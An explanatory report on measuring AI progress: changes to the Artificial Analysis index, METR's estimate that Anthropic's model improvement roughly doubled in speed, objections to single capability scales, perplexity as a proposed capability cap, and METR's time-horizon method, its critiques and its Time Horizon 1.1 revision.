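Each new version of the index gives the same model a new score, so reading the scores as a trend would wrongly suggest that AI got much worse at the start of 2026 and slightly worse again in the fall. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Gemini 3 Pro had 73 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 70 under the old version. Under version 4.0, they had 48 and 49, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, which reversed their order. Smaller updates change scores too. Opus 5 scored 61 in July and 63 in August, when Artificial Analysis switched to newer grading models and a newer version of one test. Raschka, who maintains an online gallery of model designs that includes the index, warns that comparing scores from different versions mixes changes in the tests with changes in the models.

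A new version of the index can also widen the gaps between models. In version 4.3, the best open-weights model (one whose files anyone can download) was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5, the best one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 12 points behind, though its developer had not yet released the weights. Part of the increase is a change of scale, since the gap between a single model's lowest and highest effort settings also grew, from 20 to 29 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Stretching the old 3-point gap by the same factors gives only four to six points, so most of the widening probably reflects what the new tests measure. Private test sets and held-out answers now make up 60% of the index, and the open-weights gap is widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science.

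Artificial Analysis also dropped the 30 of the physics test's 70 questions that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. A model that solves all 30 of those and 61% of the other 40 would score 78% on the full test and 61% on the index's version.

Artificial Analysis tries to limit the disruption. When it dropped GPQA Diamond, a saturated set of science questions, in September, it explained that it holds back updates to keep the index stable. With version 5 it also launched a separate Progress Index, which tracks capability over time on one continuous scale. Keeping the two indexes separate is sensible, because a weighted average needs no assumptions about curves and slopes and suits a buyer choosing between current models, but can't show a trend across versions.

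### METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, together doing the work of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment.

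The main measurement came from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. According to the online notes *Epoch AI*, AECI applies Epoch's method to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The links between the internal and public scores are sparse, so its scores can't be compared directly with Epoch's.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimates.

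| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2×, with 1.3× or 3× not surprising |
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| The same, with other analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers on the index | 1.4× |

The confidence interval covers only the noise within one method of analysis. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and the low end means hardly any acceleration. METR's overall judgment is about as wide as that range, so it's a fairer summary than the interval.

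The 1.4× figure is the most serious challenge to the headline result. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its later gain is only a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the trend line for all developers is less reliable than Anthropic's. The index can't show which explanation is right, because they differ in how well benchmark scores matched real ability in the past.

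The sparse links between benchmarks matter here too. In the three-model example, the slope on the new benchmark was so uncertain that the latest gain could be equal to the previous one or half of it. Anthropic has far more data, but an error in how steeply scores rise on its newer internal benchmarks could still make progress appear to change speed, because it would distort the recent rate and leave the older one mostly intact.

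Outsiders can't check how large this problem is, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the cause of the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

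The number also matters for risk assessments and forecasts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-driven research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI without human help, possibly less than a year away. Such an extrapolation needs a precise rate, but METR's highest estimate is more than two and a half times its lowest.

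The baseline is also unusual because it starts in March 2024, about when Ho and colleagues found their earlier acceleration. If both findings are right, Anthropic's recent pace is well over three times the frontier's pace before that acceleration. The two studies used different benchmarks and sets of models, so multiplying their results gives only a rough estimate.

### Objections to a single scale

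The index's units are arbitrary, so a reader can't tell from a value of 150 alone what a model can do. Epoch AI provides a chart that converts any index value into an expected score on each benchmark. Ho and colleagues also suggest measuring progress in jumps between familiar models, such as the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Doubling every score on an index or adding 100 to it doesn't change the ratio of the recent rate of progress to the earlier rate. The ratio changes only if the scale stretches more in one place than another, as it does when the slopes are wrong. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured this effect while using a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how fast the price of AI services falls at constant quality. Removing the benchmarks with signs of contamination barely changed the ranking of the models, which correlated at 0.998 with the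 original. But it moved the estimated yearly price change, a fall of 0.73 log points, by 0.49. Speed comparisons also depend on the distances between models, and a stable ranking is not evidence that those distances are right.

The distances between models can also differ from people's impressions of progress. In the paper's longer dataset, the step from an early GPT-3 model to GPT-4 is 0.6 units and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.0, although many people were less impressed by GPT-5. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel gradual, and that the estimates for the oldest models are unreliable.

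The index gives each model one number, but models' abilities are uneven. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its number predicts, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, where models work out where a photo was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data in which two factors explain most of the variation in scores. One resembles the index, and the other, which the analyst named "Claudiness", combines strong coding with weak vision and math.

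They reply that one number still predicts most scores well. The objection matters more for agents than for models in general, because a company's score on a general index can rise from math gains while its agents don't improve. Epoch now also publishes separate indexes for software engineering and math, and the software index is more useful for readers interested in agents.

People choose benchmarks that models can nearly do. Epoch's collection favors benchmarks that are widely used and not yet saturated. A skill that models lack completely seldom gets a popular benchmark, and a skill on which they have stopped improving gets less attention, so the index may mostly track skills that are improving quickly. Dropping benchmarks at random, as Ho and colleagues did, can't reveal this bias if all the benchmarks share it. They acknowledge that their set probably leans toward math and reasoning and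 falls far short of covering economically useful work, but reply that anyone can refit the index to benchmarks they trust more. Refitting can help with these known imbalances, but not with skills that no benchmark measures.

*Frontier Lag* found that two of its main results kept their direction when it replaced Epoch's index with Artificial Analysis's. This agreement is only limited support for those results, because both indexes draw from much the same pool of tests.

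### Predicting time horizons from other benchmarks

An index would mean more if it could be converted into something concrete, such as METR's time horizon, which measures agents by how long their tasks take people. Ho and colleagues took the models that had both numbers, fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of them, and tested it on the rest. The result was:

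time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-5 at high effort, with a capability of 2.65, gets a horizon of about three hours. Each extra unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40. If capability rose by 0.55 units a year, the horizon would double about every four months.

The index predicted the held-out models' horizons with an R² of 0.85. Only 18 of the 38 individual benchmarks shared enough models with METR's data to test, and most of those did worse than the index, with a median R² of 0.62. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75. FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, where a close fit is easy to get by luck. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning that its predictions were worse than guessing the average horizon every time. This is surprising because SWE-bench Verified tests coding and METR's tasks are mostly software work,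 and it is a reason not to convert any single benchmark's score into hours.

The 0.85 figure is less impressive than it sounds. Capability and time horizons both rose steadily over the period, so a model's release date alone would predict a good deal. The conversion is also steep, so it magnifies small errors. An error of 0.1 units, half the spread among the ten best models in the paper, changes the predicted horizon by about 45%.

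The conversion would be most useful for the newest models, since METR's own measurements become unreliable for time horizons above 16 hours. But Ho and colleagues fitted it to models with horizons of a few hours or less, so it is also least trustworthy for the newest ones.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Another approach avoids tasks altogether. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and only the probability p of the token that really comes next counts:

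perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

If a model gives the correct next tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. The measure has no verifier to exploit and no pass mark to saturate, and fresh text is easy to obtain.

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise the limits only with adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

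Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with others on the measure, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that developers could easily game it. He also argued that limiting it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks instead of from predicting text.

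The history of the indexes supports his first and last points. The models that set new records on Epoch's index after October 2024 were all reasoning models, which companies train with a great deal of reinforcement learning. Much of the progress on agent benchmarks in those years could therefore have happened with little change in perplexity. A company that had reached an agreed limit on perplexity could keep making its agents better at long tasks.

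## Measuring agents by the length of task they can complete

METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit than an index does, the time people need to do the same work. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025), METR timed skilled people on 170 tasks, ran agents on the same tasks, and estimated the task length at which each agent fails half the time. That length is the agent's *50% time horizon*. An agent with a one-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take people an hour.

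### Timing people

The three suites that METR combined cover tasks that take people anywhere from one second to 30 hours.

| Suite | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the shell script from four file names (3 seconds) |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Convert data to a new format, working out the rules from examples (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Make a model-training script run as fast as possible |

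HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Even its shortest tasks were too long for the oldest models, and GPT-3 scored 0%. METR therefore wrote SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), a set of single-step tasks such as guessing which of four files contains a password. The task writers didn't look at models' results while they worked, so they couldn't favor tasks that current models fail.

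For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience. They worked in the same environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens. On HCAST, they earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks, using a program that could time answers of a second or two. In total, people spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts.

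METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. METR chose the geometric mean because it predicted agents' results better. For 21 HCAST tasks, METR's researchers estimated the length. RE-Bench tasks have no set endpoint, so METR set their length at eight hours. To pass one, an agent has to match the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours.

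Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a pass or a fail.

### Fitting the curve

METR assumes that an agent's log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time the human time doubles:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log2(t)

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task, t is the time a human takes in minutes, and the first logarithm is natural. α is the agent's log-odds on a one-minute task, and β is the drop in log-odds each time the task length doubles. A program finds the α and β that best match the agent's passes and failures. Each task in a family of n similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, gets a weight of 1/√n so that large families don't dominate.

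Suppose the fit gives α = 4.8 and β = 0.6.

| Human time | log2(t) | Log-odds | Predicted pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2 | 3.6 | 97% |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 256 minutes | 8 | 0 | 50% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 10 | −1.2 | 23% |

A 50% pass rate has log-odds of 0, so log2(t) = 4.8 / 0.6 = 8 and the 50% horizon is 256 minutes. An 80% pass rate has log-odds of 1.39, so log2(t) = (4.8 − 1.39) / 0.6 = 5.69 and the 80% horizon is about 52 minutes.

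The example is typical of METR's suite. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average β of roughly 0.6. With that slope, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, and the paper found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

### One scale for three suites

The formula closely resembles item response theory, but METR sets a task's difficulty to the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, rather than inferring it from the models' scores, as Epoch does for whole benchmarks.

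Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts SWAA and RE-Bench on the same scale, even though almost no model has informative scores on both. GPT-3 solved 65% of the SWAA tasks and none of the RE-Bench tasks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved all of SWAA and 4% of RE-Bench. METR can also compute each agent's time horizon separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the older ones' results. But every horizon depends on the assumption that the time a task takes humans is a good guide to how hard it is for agents.

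### The trend from 2019 to 2025

The paper's later version, which includes o3, puts GPT-2's horizon at 2 seconds and o3's at about 110 minutes, nearly 12 doublings in about six years. METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons and found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days.

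Growth already looked faster in 2024 and 2025, but METR had only seven leading models from that period and didn't rely on them. Agents would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, around mid-2029 if the long trend continued, and probably in 2027 if the recent trend did. METR reported that by January 2026 horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which is a doubling every three and a half months.

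The December 2025 blog post *How to game the METR plot* argues that steady growth is almost built into METR's method, because once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost certain to land on the trend. This is a fair warning about small task suites, but it can't explain six years of growth. METR fits each curve without using the model's release date, so the line would have flattened if models had stopped improving.

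Jonas Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's later data in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026). The curves fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but very different forecasts.

### Common misreadings

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, not to how long an agent can work by itself. METR explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go and look up less.

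Agents can complete some tasks longer than their horizon, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* loosely describes the horizon as the longest task an agent can complete, and only then gives the method correctly. The agent in the example completes 23% of 17-hour tasks, and o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, completed several tasks that take people more than four hours. Agents also fail many tasks well below their horizon, so a person can't safely hand over everything shorter. The example agent fails almost a quarter of the tasks that take people about an hour.

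An agent's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time on average, but its chance of success varies between tasks of that length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

For METR, a long task is one where each step depends on the last, such as fixing a complex system in which every repair reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour math problems still count as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

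An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a day of anyone's job. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program checks the result, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score.

METR measured part of this difference by rating its HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as coordinating in real time or using up a limited resource. The average task had 3.2 kinds, and none had more than eight. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would involve between nine and 15. On HCAST, each additional kind of messiness lowered the pass rate by about eight percentage points beyond what the task's length predicted. But agents improved about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the others.

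### Whose time counts

People who know a project can work on it much faster than people who don't. METR's hired professionals took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers on four real issues from one of METR's own code projects.

The easiest issue for the maintainers was to add comments to ten Python files, which took them about five minutes and took a hired programmer 93 minutes. Three AI models failed it in about 30 attempts. Their results on METR's suite fit failure on a 93-minute task much better than failure on a five-minute one. METR therefore suggests defining a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. The comparison is small, but it matches the large gap between maintainers' and automated judgments on SWE-bench Verified.

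Hired people also failed often, succeeding in 286 of 558 attempts in HCAST and RE-Bench. METR ignores failed attempts when it calculates a task's length, because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to agents. For example, the pay scheme could make it worthwhile to give up early and start another task. But leaving out the failures probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are, since often fewer than half of the people who tried them succeeded.

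METR also calculated a horizon for people and got about an hour and a half, although it had paid them for up to eight hours a task. It considers that figure artificially low. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* treats the human failures as real and looks for the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than people. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. This is an interesting definition of human level, but it depends entirely on failure rates that the pay scheme distorted.

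Nathan Witkin makes a broader criticism in *Against the METR graph* (2026), an essay for the AI news site Transformer. He thinks contamination may affect almost two-thirds of the HCAST tasks in the paper, and he estimates that models' training data contains solutions to about a third of them. He considers the way METR's HCAST team collected human times a worse problem than contamination.

METR (2026) reports evidence against a large effect from contamination. About 15% of the tasks in its later suite are public, and leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few long tasks can affect the estimate. This check can't detect private tasks based on public material,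 so it doesn't fully answer Witkin.

### Length and difficulty

METR's formula assumes that going from a 3-minute task to a 30-minute task adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by reanalyzing METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks from the later suite, using a line that could bend to fit the data.

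The line was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. For agents, a task that takes people half an hour is hardly more difficult than one that takes two minutes. Agents therefore need to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's chart.

METR's screen recordings suggest a possible reason. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which takes an agent far less time. If most of a ten-minute task is spent reading, its length doesn't show how hard the rest of the work is.

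The flexible line predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight line did on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these models, the new horizon fell outside METR's original 95% confidence interval.

But the bend barely affects the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also gives each model an ability score that isn't measured in minutes. When they rescaled those scores to fit METR's chart, the two matched almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's horizons therefore seem to be a good measure of models' ability at software tasks, even where the number of minutes is misleading. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the line could bend again for tasks longer than those in the suite.

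### Errors in the human times

The time people take to complete the same task can vary widely. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. The post, published on November 29, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain:

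- Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.
- Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time is stable because an error that changes every task's length by the same factor cancels out. If the people METR timed had all taken twice as long, every horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would be the same. Even the factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or about eight months of progress on the original trend.

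An error that depends on task length is much more serious because it changes the estimated doubling time. Suppose an agent's measured horizon rises from one hour to eight hours in a year, doubling every four months. If the one-hour figure is correct but the tasks that METR lists as eight hours really take four, the horizon actually doubled every six months.

This kind of error affected METR's test on SWE-bench Verified. METR calculated horizons from OpenAI reviewers' estimates of how long each task would take, and these horizons doubled about every 70 days. On METR's own tasks, the horizons of models from 2024 doubled every 143 days. METR then timed people on four SWE-bench Verified tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, which took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two tasks estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours. The reviewers had pictured a programmer who already knew the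 code, and this seems to have affected the short tasks most. Weak models mainly solve short tasks, so their horizons came out too short and progress looked too fast.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and this could change the doubling time. The post asks METR for the data.

Random noise in task times can also inflate the horizons of the best agents, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated. METR estimates that correcting for this would shorten the 50% horizons of leading models by around 30%, but can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

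The shape of the curve adds more uncertainty. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and the formula can only account for this by flattening the whole curve. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, although the hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one. A mistake in METR's fitting program had also flattened the curves, and correcting it in March 2026 shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

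The 80% horizon is even less certain. Moss argues that METR's estimates are about ten times too long because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. METR's alternative curves instead made those estimates up to twice as long for recent models.

### Other kinds of work

In July 2025, METR estimated horizons on nine other benchmarks. For software, science questions and math contests, the best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. Horizons for tasks that required using a graphical interface or a website were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled more slowly, about every 20 months.

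Many of these estimates are rough. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR couldn't measure β and assumed it was 0.6. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, where the real β is much higher, that assumption made progress look faster than it was. In a later reply on Transformer, Witkin objects that many of the human times are annotators' guesses and that AI companies train their models heavily for all of these benchmarks, so he doesn't accept the other benchmarks as independent support for METR's trend. His objection is a strong reason to doubt the exact doubling times, but guessed times are unlikely to explain a 40- to 100-fold gap between computer use and math.

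On some benchmarks, the method doesn't work because longer tasks aren't much harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which reflects the slow decline in accuracy more than the model's ability. People can also skip through a video, so its length isn't a good measure of how long they need to answer.

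METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if β is below 0.25 for more than half of the models, because when β is small, a tiny change in the pass rate moves the horizon a great deal. Under the formula, the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon at β = 0.6, 47 times at β = 0.25, and about 15,000 times at β = 0.1.

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, is harder to explain. Jobs that pay more should generally take longer, but a job's price didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. An unusual field can't be the reason, because the jobs are similar to the work in METR's own suite. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that covered a wide range of paid work and found only a weak link between how long a task takes people and whether AI succeeds at it. The strong link in METR's suite may therefore be partly due to the tasks in it.

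### METR's list of limitations

In January 2026, Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, wrote on METR's website that many people overstated the precision of the time horizons and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't support. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% better than the last.

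Several of his other points concern choices METR could reasonably have made differently. Using the ordinary average of human times instead of the geometric mean would raise task lengths by about 25%. Top engineers at AI companies would be faster than the people METR hired. METR also mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, which could bias the results. Because companies can train models on almost any task a program can grade, performance on such tasks probably overstates performance on real work.

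Kwa also explains why METR doesn't publish horizons for 99% reliability, which many real uses would need. Measuring them would take around 300 very different tasks at each length, with fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% were broken, every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

Very long horizons are hard to define because METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that last months involve other people. Nobody has specified whether an agent with a three-year horizon would get the feedback a human employee gets or have to work alone.

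Kwa still stands by the long-run trend, in which the length of task agents can complete doubles every six to seven months. The tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that grow with length should hardly change a trend measured over the whole range. He is less sure about shorter periods. His colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who also works at METR, gives the same reason for not taking Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon literally, and notes that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones.

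## How METR's own task suite ran out of hard tasks

To measure an agent's time horizon, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails. Most tasks in its first suite took people eight hours or less, as METR noted in February 2026, and the best agents were already completing nearly all of them. METR therefore enlarged the suite in January and introduced a second one in November.

### Time Horizon 1.1

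The January revision, called Time Horizon 1.1, increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, changed the definition or human completion time of 53 others, and left the remaining 102 original tasks unchanged. The new tasks all came from HCAST, one of the three collections in the first suite, and had passed METR's quality checks too late for the 2025 paper.

The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest, whereas it had measured six of the 14 in the smaller suite.

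The extra tasks made the results more precise. On the old suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval was 4.4 times that. On the new suite, its horizon was 320 minutes, and the upper end was 2.3 times that. The new interval still runs from under three hours to over 12, which METR calls very wide.

METR also switched the software that runs the tests from its own program, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute. To see whether this affected the results, it ran five models on the old tasks in both programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Only o3 and GPT-4o had significantly different pass rates, and both did better in Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts suited them. On the new tasks, the three models tested in both programs had almost the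 same horizons in each. METR concluded that the new tasks and chance explained most of the changes, and that the software explained a small share.

### Older models fell and newer ones rose

METR re-estimated time horizons on the new suite for only 14 of the 33 models that had them on the old one. Companies had withdrawn some of the others, and some had never been near the frontier. Testing GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes to the harness. METR tested o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 on the new tasks shortly before OpenAI withdrew them.

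The table shows seven of the re-estimated models.

| Model | Old suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
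| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

On the new suite, the measured horizons of both versions of GPT-4 fell and those of all five models from 2025 rose, which makes progress look faster. GPT-5 came out 21 months after the second GPT-4 in the table. Its horizon was 16 times as long as that model's on the old suite, a doubling every 5.2 months. For the same two models on the new suite, it was 59 times as long, a doubling every 3.6 months.

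For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of horizons fell from 165 days to 131, or from 4.6-fold growth a year to 6.9-fold. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89, or from about 10-fold growth a year to 17-fold.

METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no strict rules for choosing them. It considers the new suite better overall and thinks the improvement justifies the change in the trend. The new doubling time is just inside the old one's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But METR points out that this interval shows how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share most of their tasks, so a shift of 34 days is more surprising than it would be if all the tasks were new.

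*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treated the revision as confirmation that progress had sped up in 2024. The old suite had already shown the faster pace, but the revision is weak confirmation because it reused many of the same models and tasks. The post predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of companies' spending on computing power.

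### The stitched trend

Time Horizon 1.1 has no results for models from before 2023, so it can't show the whole trend since 2019. METR therefore used a *stitched trend*, one line fitted to measurements from different task suites. The trend combined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones for every later model. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as on the old suite alone, although the line fit the points slightly less well.

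The revision hardly changed the long trend because it hardly changed the endpoints. There are 13.1 doublings between GPT-2's two seconds in February 2019 and Claude Opus 4.5's 289 minutes in November 2025, or 13.2 with the new figure of 320 minutes. The large changes were in the middle, where GPT-4 dropped further below the trend line. A reader who saw only the stitched figure would miss that the estimate for recent years had changed by a fifth.

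Stitching assumes that the three oldest models would have had the same horizons on the new suite, which METR couldn't check. If all three horizons had halved, as those of the GPT-4 models roughly did, there would be 14.2 doublings over the same period, and the end-to-end doubling time would be about 5.7 months instead of 6.1. The assumption is fairly safe for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Their horizons are only seconds long and depend mostly on the single-step SWAA tasks, and both suites contain 66 of those. It is shakier for GPT-3.5, which is closest to GPT-4.

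### Why long horizons became unstable

On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a horizon of about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours, which is no better than Opus 4.5, to 66 hours, which is above her forecast for December.

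Such intervals arise because the horizon of a strong agent lies where the suite has few tasks, so it depends on extending the curve. A simplified case with two points shows how sensitive this is. Suppose an agent passes 90% of one-hour tasks. METR's formula, in which log-odds fall steadily each time the task length doubles, then gives these horizons for different pass rates on eight-hour tasks:

| Pass rate on eight-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
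|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 65% | 18 hours |
| 70% | 30 hours |
| 75% | 64 hours |
| 80% | 280 hours |

The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so a five-point change in the success rate on them is one or two tasks. Raising that rate from 50% to 65% adds 10 hours to the time horizon, while raising it from 75% to 80% adds more than 200.

When METR left out the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven, and almost all of the drop came from four RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.5 had passed them 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 passed three of them every time and the fourth 86% of the time. METR thinks these scores are legitimate, since the tasks involve optimization, which Opus 4.6 is especially good at.

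Errors in the analysis also matter more for the strongest models. The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 was *regularization*, a penalty that favored flat curves. A flatter curve falls more slowly on long tasks, so a strong model's curve drops to 50% success at a longer task length, which makes its horizon too long. Weak models' horizons come out too short, so the mistake also made progress look faster than it was.

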